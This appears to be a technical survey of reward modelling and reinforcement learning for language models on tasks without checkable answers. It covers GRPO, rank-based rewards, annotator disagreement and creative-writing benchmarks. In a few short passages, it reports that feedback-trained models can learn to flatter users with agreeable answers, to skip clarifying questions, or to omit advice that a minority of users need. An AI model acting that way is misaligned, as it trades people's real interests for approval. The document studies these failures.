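# Negative examples and penalties in training language models on tasks without a checkable answer

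## How a score becomes a penalty

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers fit it to preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one an annotator chose. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, they use its scores as rewards to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. If the policy writes a condolence message and the reward model gives it 0.9, that score alone does not determine whether training raises or lowers the message's probability.

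### Scores without a zero point

Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a person would choose response a over response b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1.1 gives 75 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. The formula uses only the gap, and so does the training loss, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *RRC* as the negative logarithm of this probability, with the annotator's choice in the place of a. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. No comparison links the scores of condolences to those of limericks.

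A trained reward model has some offset for each prompt, but the preference data doesn't determine that offset. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a response is bad, and scoring 3.0 doesn't make a limerick better than a condolence that scores 0.9. A score is low only relative to a chosen level, called the baseline. A response's advantage is its reward relative to that baseline. Training pushes the response's probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

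In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) recall the classical result that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy, provided that the baseline does not depend on the response in question. This is because probabilities sum to one, so an equal push on everything the policy might write has no effect on average. But each training update uses only a small sample, perhaps eight messages per prompt, and the baseline determines which of those the update pushes down. With no baseline, a message scoring 0.9 would be pushed up merely because 0.9 is above an arbitrary zero.

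### Where the line goes

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, learns its baseline by training a second network, the critic, to predict the reward the policy will earn, given the prompt and the text so far. Because the critic makes a new prediction at every token (a word or part of a word), the advantage can differ from one part of a message to the next. The critic is another large model to train, and Wang and colleagues say this often makes PPO complex and unstable.

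Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses, scores them all, and computes

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The group's mean reward replaces the critic's prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, explains that the average reward of enough samples estimates the reward the policy can expect on that prompt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this mean is the only baseline in GRPO. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a message opens warmly but closes with a tactless line about moving on, and scores below the mean, the warm opening is penalized too.

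A third kind of baseline uses stored responses. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled up to five responses per prompt from the starting model before reinforcement learning, scored them, and subtracted their mean score from every reward during PPO. If the stored condolences averaged 1.2, a new one scoring 1.5 would receive +0.3 and one scoring 0.9 would receive −0.3. Four new messages that all scored about 1.5 would all receive positive values, which cannot happen with a group mean. However, PPO's critic learns to predict the shifted reward, and PPO subtracts that prediction as well. A perfect critic would therefore cancel the correction, so the stored baseline can help only where the critic is wrong.

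The method seemed to help. On 100 prompts testing harmlessness, the Llama 7B policy trained this way beat plain PPO on 32.4 per cent, lost on 14.7 and tied on the rest. GPT-4 judged the responses, and human annotators decided the cases where it gave no clear verdict. Results also improved with more stored responses. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a separate reward model scored the new policy higher than plain PPO in 49.2 per cent of comparisons with one stored response, 52.4 with three and 54.4 with five. A single stored response is apparently too noisy to be a useful baseline. The work is now mostly of historical interest, since sampling a group of responses provides a fresh baseline at every step.

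### Four condolence messages

A numerical example helps show the consequences of GRPO's formula. Suppose the policy writes four condolence messages and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9. In a second group of four, the messages are almost equally good and score 1.52, 1.51, 1.50 and 1.47. Both groups have a mean of 1.5, but the population standard deviation (which divides by four) is 0.394 in the first group and 0.0187 in the second.

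| Place in the group | Spread-out scores | GRPO advantage | Near-equal scores | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.0 | 1.27 | 1.52 | 1.07 |
| Second | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.53 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Last | 0.9 | −1.52 | 1.47 | −1.60 |

Under the reward model's formula, a person would choose the best message over the last with a probability of 75 per cent in the first group and 51 per cent in the second. The last message in the second group receives the larger penalty, even though choices within that group would be close to chance.

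Dividing by the standard deviation rescales each group so that the average squared advantage is exactly 1, whatever the messages are like, and every prompt gets the same total push to divide among its messages. GRPO therefore multiplies the deviations in the first group by about 2.5 and those in the second by about 53. An error of 0.02 in one of the reward model's scores hardly matters in the first group, but in the second it can change which message ranks first.

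Subtracting the mean makes each advantage depend only on how a message compares with the rest of its group, with or without the division. Taking 10 off every score in the first group would leave the advantages unchanged. Four tender messages and four callous ones therefore get the same advantages if their scores are equally far apart. The worst tender message gets −1.52, and the least callous of the others gets +1.27. The classical argument is that this causes no error over many samples, because the policy moves towards the better end of what it already writes. The callous message that was rewarded here will be penalised once the policy has learned to write kinder ones. But an individual penalty shows only that a message scored below the mean of its group on that draw.

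Groups of two are the extreme case. Whatever the two scores, each lies half the gap away from the mean, and half the gap is also the standard deviation. The advantages are always +1 and −1. As Gao and colleagues note, normalisation keeps nothing of the difference except its sign. Two messages scoring 1.500 and 1.501 get the full push in opposite directions, while two scoring exactly 1.5 get none, since the formula would divide zero by zero and implementations set the result to zero. (Many also add a tiny constant to the denominator, which softens the jump only for gaps of about the size of the constant.)

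The harm from amplified near-ties depends on where the small differences come from. If they are random with respect to the content, the pushes cancel out over many prompts and only add noise to training. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, gives a lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's update under GRPO's normalisation, and this bound grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the prompt's rewards. With the same amount of noise in the scores, the bound is about 440 times higher for the group of condolences with the closer scores than for the other group. Small differences can also be systematic. A reward model that always takes off 0.03 for a message without a comforting cliché will produce the same small difference thousands of times, and the division turns it into a full-sized penalty each time.

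One simple remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The last message in the near-equal group would then get −0.03 and the last in the spread-out group −0.6, a penalty twenty times as large. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), which analyzes GRPO and two variants under right-or-wrong rewards, argues that dividing by the standard deviation changes what training aims at, while subtracting the mean does not. For open-ended tasks, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped the division because it amplifies noise in dense rewards, which take many values rather than just 0 and 1. Their model did better than one trained with ordinary GRPO on chat and creative-writing benchmarks, but they had also multiplied each reward by a measure of how different the response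 was from the others in its group, so this comparison doesn't show whether dropping the division contributed to the gain.

Evidence from a checkable task, however, gives a reason not to treat the division as a mere mistake. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. Over five runs, models trained with plain GRPO produced the right format 76 per cent of the time. Models trained without the division never did, and their average accuracy was 29.3 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for plain GRPO. The two rewards were in competition, so the failure may not carry over to a task with a single score, such as writing a condolence message.

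### Keeping only the order

If the sizes of the gaps between scores are untrustworthy, a method can use only the ranking. *GOPO* (group ordinal policy optimization; Choi, Saha and colleagues, February 2026) sorts the group by score, gives the best response an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. Four condolence messages therefore get advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 in both the spread-out group and the near-equal one.

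Choi and colleagues reason that because reward models learn from comparisons, the order in which they rank two responses is reliable, but the size of the score difference is often noisy and badly calibrated. They tested this idea on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and 8 sampled responses per prompt. Nearly all runs used a Skywork reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two main tasks were TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and UltraChat (general conversation). GPT-5 compared the GOPO and GRPO responses, shown in random order, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the majority of the five verdicts decided the winner.

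On summaries, the 8B model trained with GOPO won 52 to 61 per cent of comparisons across all eight checkpoints and all three sampling temperatures. It did less well on conversation, which is closer to a condolence message. It won 46 to 59 per cent there, with five of the 24 results below 50 per cent, though it won 56 to 59 per cent at the final checkpoint. The 1.7B model won 50 to 54 per cent at the end of its UltraChat training. The paper's statement that a GOPO policy will tie or win whenever training stops does not fit the five results below 50 per cent.

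The stronger claim is that GOPO learns faster. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the training steps, and at that point its responses won 50 to 53 per cent of comparisons against the fully trained GRPO model. The validation reward comes from the same reward model used in training, so the win rates are more informative, and they show GOPO roughly matching the fully trained GRPO model early in training.

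I think the argument for ranks is only partly right, because the gap between two scores carries useful information. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap is the log-odds of the preference, so it estimates how likely the order is to be right. The second and third messages in the spread-out group scored 1.6 and 1.5, which makes their order 52 per cent likely to match a person's choice. GRPO gives them 0.25 and 0, while GOPO gives them 0.67 and −0.67, pushing one up and the other down with equal force. A reward model is least reliable when ordering near-ties like this, whether because annotators disagree on such pairs or because the model never learned the difference.

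Ranks also don't cure the amplification in the near-equal group. GRPO's division already discards how widely a group's scores spread. GOPO also discards the spacing within the group, which limits the effect of wild scores but invents differences among near-equal ones. Suppose seven of eight messages score within a hundredth of a point of one another, and the eighth scores far lower because it blames the bereaved. GRPO sensibly gives the eighth about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. GOPO gives the eighth −2, but it also gives −1.43 to a good message that happened to come seventh. If the outlier is instead a message that the reward model mistakenly scored far too high, GRPO gives it 2.65 and pushes all seven good messages down. GOPO caps the mistaken reward at 2 and still raises the best three of the other seven.

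The experiments cannot show how much of the gain comes from this insurance, because GOPO also takes larger steps. GRPO's average squared advantage is 1. GOPO's is 4(G+1)/(3(G−1)), or 1.71 for groups of eight, so the random part of the update is about 31 per cent larger. Choi and colleagues prove this, connect it to faster convergence, and show that the policy drifts from its starting point faster under GOPO. Some optimisers rescale the gradient and would undo part of the difference, but the reward would still count for more relative to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its reference model, usually a fixed copy of the policy from before this training. A GRPO run with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would separate the two explanations.

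*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) also replaces scores with ranks within the group. Its published procedure, which is for tasks with checkable answers, sorts by a correctness check first and then uses a ranking model for what remains.

### Rewards from comparisons alone

The August 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues also arrives at ranks, but it starts from a problem with generative reward models. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses, reasons about them in writing and names the better one. Such models rank responses well. To use one in GRPO, developers have usually had it compare each sample with a reference response, and taken as the score the probability it assigns to the answer "this response is better". After a paragraph of written reasoning, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. In a related model that graded one response at a time, Wang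 and colleagues found 88 per cent of the probabilities in the outer two tenths of the scale.

Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) uses the verdicts and ignores the probabilities. It has two forms. In the first, each sampled response is compared with every other response in the group, and its reward is its number of wins times a constant. Verdicts can be circular (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a), so a further step finds the order that contradicts as few of them as possible. The second form compares each response with a fixed set of responses written by a reference model, called anchors, and counts how many it beats.

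The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy that reasons before it answers, trained with GRPO and reward models of the same size. AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 measure the percentage of the policy's responses that a judge model prefers to GPT-4's. WildBench grades each response, and its scores go up to 100. The first row gives the policy's results before GRPO, when it had only had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses.

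| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Ordinary scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Generative model, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Generative model, wins in the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Generative model, anchors beaten | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Anchors beaten, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

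Extra computation does not explain the gain. Using reward models of 3 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many queries as RRC. The probability method then scored 32.8 per cent on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1 per cent with averaged probabilities. RRC scored 36.4 per cent with wins in the group and 35.8 per cent with anchors.

Counting wins can space advantages evenly, as GOPO does, but without GOPO's enlarged steps. When eight responses stand in a consistent order, their win counts run from 7 down to 0. GRPO turns these into evenly spaced advantages from 1.53 to −1.53, as long as all eight follow the required format, which earns a separate reward. The results therefore suggest that ranks can help without the enlarged steps, but they do not quite prove it for an ordinary reward model. The fair comparison, which used the same generative model for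 both rewards, compared ranks with probabilities that had already collapsed to near 0 or 1, and almost any graded reward might improve on those.

When comparisons produce a consistent order, adjacent responses differ by exactly one win, however large or small the gap in quality. Win counts then cannot reflect how much better one response is than another, although Wang and colleagues also say they do. Gao and colleagues add a further problem: wins within a group always sum to the same total, so the average in a group of eight is 3.5 whether the messages are bad or good. Updates depend only on how responses compare within the group. They cannot raise that average, so a developer would see a flat reward curve whether the policy improved or got worse.

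Anchors fix both faults in the reward. Two messages of nearly equal quality tend to beat the same anchors, so they can tie, and the reward rises when a policy improves from beating two anchors to beating seven. Anchors can require more comparisons than the round robin, although the paper presents them as the scalable option. The main experiments use eight samples and eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons per prompt, while the round robin takes 28. The reported training time was still shorter with anchors, at 10.6 hours against 13.2, with the anchors written in advance.

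The anchor count then goes into GRPO's formula like any other reward. Suppose three condolence messages beat all eight anchors and a fourth beats seven. The mean is 7.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth message gets an advantage of −1.73 even though it beat seven of the eight reference responses.

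## Where preference data is ambiguous

When an annotator compares two condolence messages, the data records only which one they chose. The rejected message may have named the wrong relative, mentioned God to someone who doesn't believe, or been good but slightly worse than the other. The annotator may also have clicked on the wrong message. All four cases get the same label, and in each one the reward model learns to give lower scores to messages like the rejected one.

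### What a rejection can mean

Extra labels in a few datasets show that a rejected response isn't always bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also labels each response in its pairs as good, normal or bad. Some pairs contain two good responses, so the annotator had to reject a good one, and in others the annotator chose one bad response over another. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which presents the creative-writing test WritingPreferenceBench, reports that the median rejected text in English had a grade of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The grading guide describes a 2 as well structured and complete but predictable. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of Reddit stories and found many of the losing ones dry or hard to follow. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing stories.

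In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two conversation datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as divergent if the annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 divergent pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair.

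| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20 | 0 |

Careful people can differ about length, format and taste, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement isn't annotator error. Their definition of divergence favours that conclusion because it excludes pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference, where carelessness or guessing is most likely to decide the choice. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators why they chose as they did. Still, only 14 and 24 per cent of these splits involved an error in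 one of the responses.

### One number for very different splits

If 60 of 100 annotators choose message A over message B, the gap between scores that best fits the Bradley-Terry formula is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that the formula assumes every response has an underlying strength, which people's choices reflect noisily. Under that assumption, everyone leans slightly towards A and would choose it six times in ten. But the gap is also 0.41 if 60 people would always choose A and 40 would always choose B.

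A reward model can't distinguish evenly split preferences from indifference. If half the annotators want a line of prayer in a message and the other half can't bear one, the gap between the reward model's scores for the message with and without the line is 0. The gap is also 0 if none of them cares. The policy gets the same training signal in both cases, even though half the readers will dislike whichever message they receive in the first case and any message will do in the second.

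Developers often discard the 60/40 split before training by taking a majority vote among the annotators, so 60/40 and 100/0 both become one win for A. Group normalisation can also turn a gap of 0.41, which accurately reflects the 60/40 split, into a full-sized penalty, as the previous section showed.

Majority voting makes sense if disagreement is noise. Suppose response A is better and each annotator independently recognises this 70 per cent of the time. A majority of three is then right 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 84 per cent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) works out a similar model in which labels become more accurate as annotators become more able or as the responses differ more in quality. When the product of squared ability and the variance in quality rises from 2 to 10, the expected share of correct labels rises from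 73 to 84 per cent. A developer can therefore get more accurate labels from the same annotators by comparing responses that differ more in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more, and comparing them would also link the scores for different kinds of writing, such as condolences and limericks.

If 70 per cent of readers sincerely prefer A and 30 per cent sincerely prefer B, collecting more votes only makes it more certain that the label will be A, which leaves out the minority's preference. One vote per pair cannot distinguish this kind of disagreement from mistakes. Asking the same people again would help, since they should often reverse a choice they made through inattention but not one that reflects a settled taste.

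Mixed tastes can even reverse the order of responses when there are more than two. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the other responses.

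For example, 100 readers might rank three condolence messages, where A is secular, B has a single line of prayer and C is religious throughout. If 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, then A beats B by 55 to 45. But B beats C every time, so B wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons overall, against 55 per cent for A and 22.5 for C. The fitted scores put B 0.53 above A, which predicts that 63 per cent of readers would choose B over A, when only 45 per cent do. Without C, A would have scored higher than B.

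Nobody ranks B last, so this particular result may be a reasonable compromise. But it means that whether training favours A or B can depend on which other messages were compared. It also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 55 readers who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would become 55 per cent for A, 50 for C and 45 for B, and A would win.

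### Recording strength, ties and spread

One remedy is to ask annotators to rate how much better the chosen response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares two ways of using this rating. A margin loss subtracts the rating from the gap between the two responses' scores before computing the loss, so the reward model must separate the scores by more than the rating to get a low loss. A scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the rating. Suppose an annotator rated the chosen response much better, which counts as 3, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the other response. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss is therefore large even though the model ranks the responses correctly. If the model instead scores the chosen response 3 points lower, the scaled loss is larger than the margin loss, at 9.15 against 6.00.

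*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the scaled loss for its 70-billion-parameter reward models, citing an earlier finding that this loss beat both alternatives. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also describes a multiplier, which it calls a margin, of 10 for good against bad, 3 for neighbouring levels and 1 for two responses at the same level. A good response that lost to another good one then has a tenth of the influence of a bad response that lost to a good one. Annotators' careless errors should also matter less if they fall mostly on close pairs.

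The scaled loss can also change which response is favored. Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer A, each with a weight of 1, and 40 find B much better, each with a weight of 3. The weighted votes are 60 for A and 120 for B, so the best-fitting gap is ln(60/120), or −0.69, which favors B. Counting every annotator equally gives +0.41, which favors A. For condolences, the scaled result may be an improvement, since it matters more to avoid hurting 40 people than to please 60 slightly. But an annotator who habitually writes "much better" counts three times as much as a more reserved colleague, and two equal-sized groups with equally strong opposite tastes still produce a gap of 0.

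Annotators can also declare a tie. The usual formula does not allow for ties, so developers either discard tied pairs or record one of the two responses as rejected. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) studies this choice in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse. Two variants that give ties their own probability used the same pairs without this decline, and their policies stayed closer to the reference model. Translation and summarisation are both less open-ended than writing a condolence message. A tie is also ambiguous, because both responses may be excellent or both useless.

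Existing reward models favour one response even when annotators see a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on MultiPref pairs. It gave its preferred response an average probability of 84 per cent on pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner, and 76 per cent on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

A more ambitious remedy replaces the single score with a distribution. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each response, so the difference between two responses follows a normal distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. If two responses have the same mean and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts a tie 68 per cent of the time and almost no strong preferences. With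 a standard deviation of 3, it predicts a tie 13 per cent of the time and a strong preference for each response 31 per cent of the time. A single-score model would give both pairs a gap of 0, so it could not distinguish them.

The strength labels are essential. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier used wins alone to train a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance. When two means are equal, that model predicts an even split whatever the variances are, so an evenly split pair gives no direct information about the variances. On MultiPref, this kind of model predicted only 53.3 per cent of annotators' choices. The newer version predicted 66.4 per cent, about the same as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

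The mean-and-variance model was also better at spotting contested pairs, but not by much. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Single-score models scored 40 to 49 per cent, even when trained on every annotator's vote. The mean-and-variance model reached 61.5 per cent on MultiPref and 58.2 on HelpSteer2. A classifier that predicts the whole spread of ratings from 1 to 5 did best on HelpSteer2, at 64.8 per cent, perhaps because it can represent two camps of annotators, whereas a bell curve has only one peak. A developer who used any of these models to filter out contested pairs would discard many good pairs and keep many contested ones.

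### Three tests of story judgement

Two prominent tests of reward models on creative writing, where taste would be expected to matter most, seem to contradict each other. *Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which was designed to remove easy clues about which text is better. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, across 51 kinds of writing, including eulogies. An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators graded the rest for creative quality. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the grades differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too far apart. That left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

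*Beyond Correctness* found that four ordinary scalar reward models, which return a single number, chose the better text 52.7 per cent of the time on average. The best model that writes out its reasoning before choosing was right 81.8 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that models trained with current methods mainly learn to detect errors, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning.

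The evidence that reasoning before judging helps is thin. The 81.8 per cent is one model's score in English, and the same model scored 73.3 per cent in Chinese. Two related models that also reason first scored 56.8 and 62.5 per cent in English. The best scalar model scored 62.6 per cent, which is well above chance on 1,200 pairs. Another of the four scalar models, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics. Its English results match those of a Skywork model nearly four times its size to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. General-purpose language models acting as judges also gained nothing from reasoning. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1 per cent in English.

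The large swings between genres deserve even less weight. AceMath's accuracy on Chinese poetry was 18.2 per cent and the larger Skywork model's was 81.8 per cent. Nearly every score in that column is a multiple of one eleventh, so the genre apparently has eleven pairs, of which AceMath got two right and Skywork got nine.

LitBench takes its labels from reader votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Fein and colleagues kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and paired those whose vote counts differed by at least 25 per cent. The test set has 2,480 pairs and the training set has 43,827. A scalar reward model trained on this data agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of test pairs, as did a generative model that named the winner without explanation. A generative model trained to reason before choosing agreed on 72 per cent, and the best judge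 not trained on the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73 per cent.

Differences in training may not fully explain the disagreement. The LitBench models were trained on tens of thousands of stories from the same forum, while those in WritingPreferenceBench were off-the-shelf models. But in *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model to judge stories and tested them on 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. The scalar model still did little better than chance.

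| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench | *Rewarding Creativity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the test labels | Trained annotators | Reddit voters | Screenwriters |
| Reward models trained on similar texts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best scalar model (%) | 62.6 (English) | 78 | 54.1 |
| Best model that reasons first (%) | 81.8 (English) | 72 | 68.3 |

Training on stories is therefore not enough, though the training labels came from different sources. Much of the training data in *Rewarding Creativity* consists of pairs on which language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed. Those two models match the screenwriters on only 60 and 62 per cent of pairs, so a scalar model trained on their consensus may have learned their preferences accurately and still failed the test. LitBench's training labels came from the same public as its test labels.

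The source of the labels may also explain why reasoning helped in two studies and hurt in the third. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench followed a written guide with standards for each genre, and the screenwriters gave reasons such as coherence and consistency of character. A model's written reasoning can follow the same steps as those judgements. Reddit readers vote without a guide. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies differ in many other ways, but the largest of the creative-writing datasets gives it some support.

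### What written criteria capture

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled CreativePreferences, a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements across seven fields, from mathematics and law to fiction and jokes. They turned choices that people had already made, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' decisions, into 42 prediction tasks, and did not ask anyone to compare texts.

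Each task has three predictors of human choices. The first uses only computer programs, which can check features such as paragraph structure. The second adds criteria written in plain words, which a language model applies to each text. For stories, one criterion is whether the rhythm holds when the text is read aloud. The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and the human choices, with the criteria scores as extra input. If this trained model predicts the choices better than the criteria do, people share some preference that the criteria don't describe.

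Judged by upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the criteria rank a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5 per cent of the time, and the trained model does so 79 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the criteria achieve 16.5 of the trained model's 29 points of improvement over guessing, or 57 per cent. On experts' lists of the best stories, the criteria do as well as the trained model. Across all fields, the gap between the criteria and the trained model is largest for community votes and smallest for expert selections, and it tends to grow with the number of people behind each judgement. Spangher and colleagues were surprised that the criteria account for about 85 per cent of the predictable part of joke upvotes on Reddit.

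A gap could mean that the researchers wrote too few criteria or poor ones, and much of the paper is an attempt to rule this out. For the r/WritingPrompts stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the criteria's figure from 60.7 to 66.5 per cent, with an estimated ceiling of 66.8. Better wording and stronger judges did not close the gap either. A gap could also mean that the trained model exploits things unrelated to quality. Controlling for those lowers the model's figure towards 73 per cent, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that 34 to 43 per cent of the shared preference is captured only by the trained model.

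The practical difference is modest. When the criteria and the trained model chose different stories as the best answer to a prompt, the trained model's choice was the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. But the two favour visibly different stories. Among 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria ranked a scene between master and apprentice that was half dialogue first, while the trained model's top choice was a monologue with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's top choice around tenth.

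Even the trained model learns only the taste that readers share. An upvote count totals thousands of readers' votes, so a story that half of them loved and half disliked looks much like one that everyone felt lukewarm about. The model gets 21 per cent of comparisons wrong, through a mix of random voting, minority tastes and qualities it failed to learn.

### Votes and thumbs from users

Upvotes are free to collect, but Fein and colleagues had to clean the data heavily. A story posted early has longer to gather votes, so they kept only pairs in which the later story had more upvotes. The story with more upvotes was also the longer one in 65 per cent of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result. When they tested a small reward model without the timing rule, its accuracy stalled at 65 per cent. Without length balancing, accuracy stalled at 70 per cent and the model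 strongly preferred longer stories.

Fein and colleagues note two biases that cleaning the data cannot remove: Reddit's users skew male and educated, and people upvote partly for social reasons. To test their reward model on new readers, they had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories the reward model ranked first and last. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 57 per cent of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41 per cent of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so most of the reward model's 78 per cent accuracy on Reddit votes apparently did not carry over to other readers or to stories written by models.

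A thumbs-down in a chat window gives a developer less information than a Reddit vote. The user saw only one response, so the developer has no second response or baseline to compare it with. One person may click for anything short of excellent and another only when insulted. The click also doesn't show what the user objected to. They may have disliked the length, spotted an error, resented a refusal that the developer wanted, or asked a vague question and received a sensible answer to a different reading of it. Zhang and colleagues found all of these among the causes of disagreement in conversation data, even though annotators had two responses to compare.

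The clicks also come only from users who choose to click. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scholarship for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms those who need the money. This happens even though every customer rates the answers truthfully.

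It also shows that how much a reader likes advice can differ from how much it helps them. A rating given a minute after reading records how the advice felt, but its value may depend on what happens to the application months later. Immediate ratings can therefore favour agreeable answers over useful ones, a problem discussed later under sycophancy.

### Averaging disagreement out or keeping it

The case for averaging is partly practical. A policy has to write one message, often without knowing who will read it, and the majority preference is a defensible guess. Some disagreement is also plainly error, which extra votes reduce. But keeping every vote is not enough to preserve the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on all the individual votes in MultiPref instead of the majority label, its average confidence fell from 79 to 67 per cent on agreed pairs and from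 66 to 58 per cent on pairs that most people had called a tie. The model was no better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones.

Disagreement is most worth keeping in the data when the developer can act on its cause. If annotators disagree because a prompt has two readings, the policy could ask which one the user means. Training on majority labels or on an automatic judge's preferences can teach it not to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner on 74 per cent of the contested pairs in MultiPref, against 73 per cent of the agreed ones. On underspecified prompts, a judge scored responses that covered several readings at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and requests for clarification at 6.94. A developer who replaces human annotators with such a judge will get a dataset in which the disagreement no longer shows and the clarifying question is usually the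 rejected response.

Once a reward model predicts a spread of scores for a response, the developer must decide how that spread should affect the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues made their reward model risk-averse, so that of two responses with the same average score, the one with the wider spread gets the lower reward. They trained the model on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some annotators were told to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer answers that did not go along with harmful requests. A response that obeys a harmful request scores well by one standard and badly by the other, so its spread is wide, and the penalty for spread made the model much less likely to prefer such responses.

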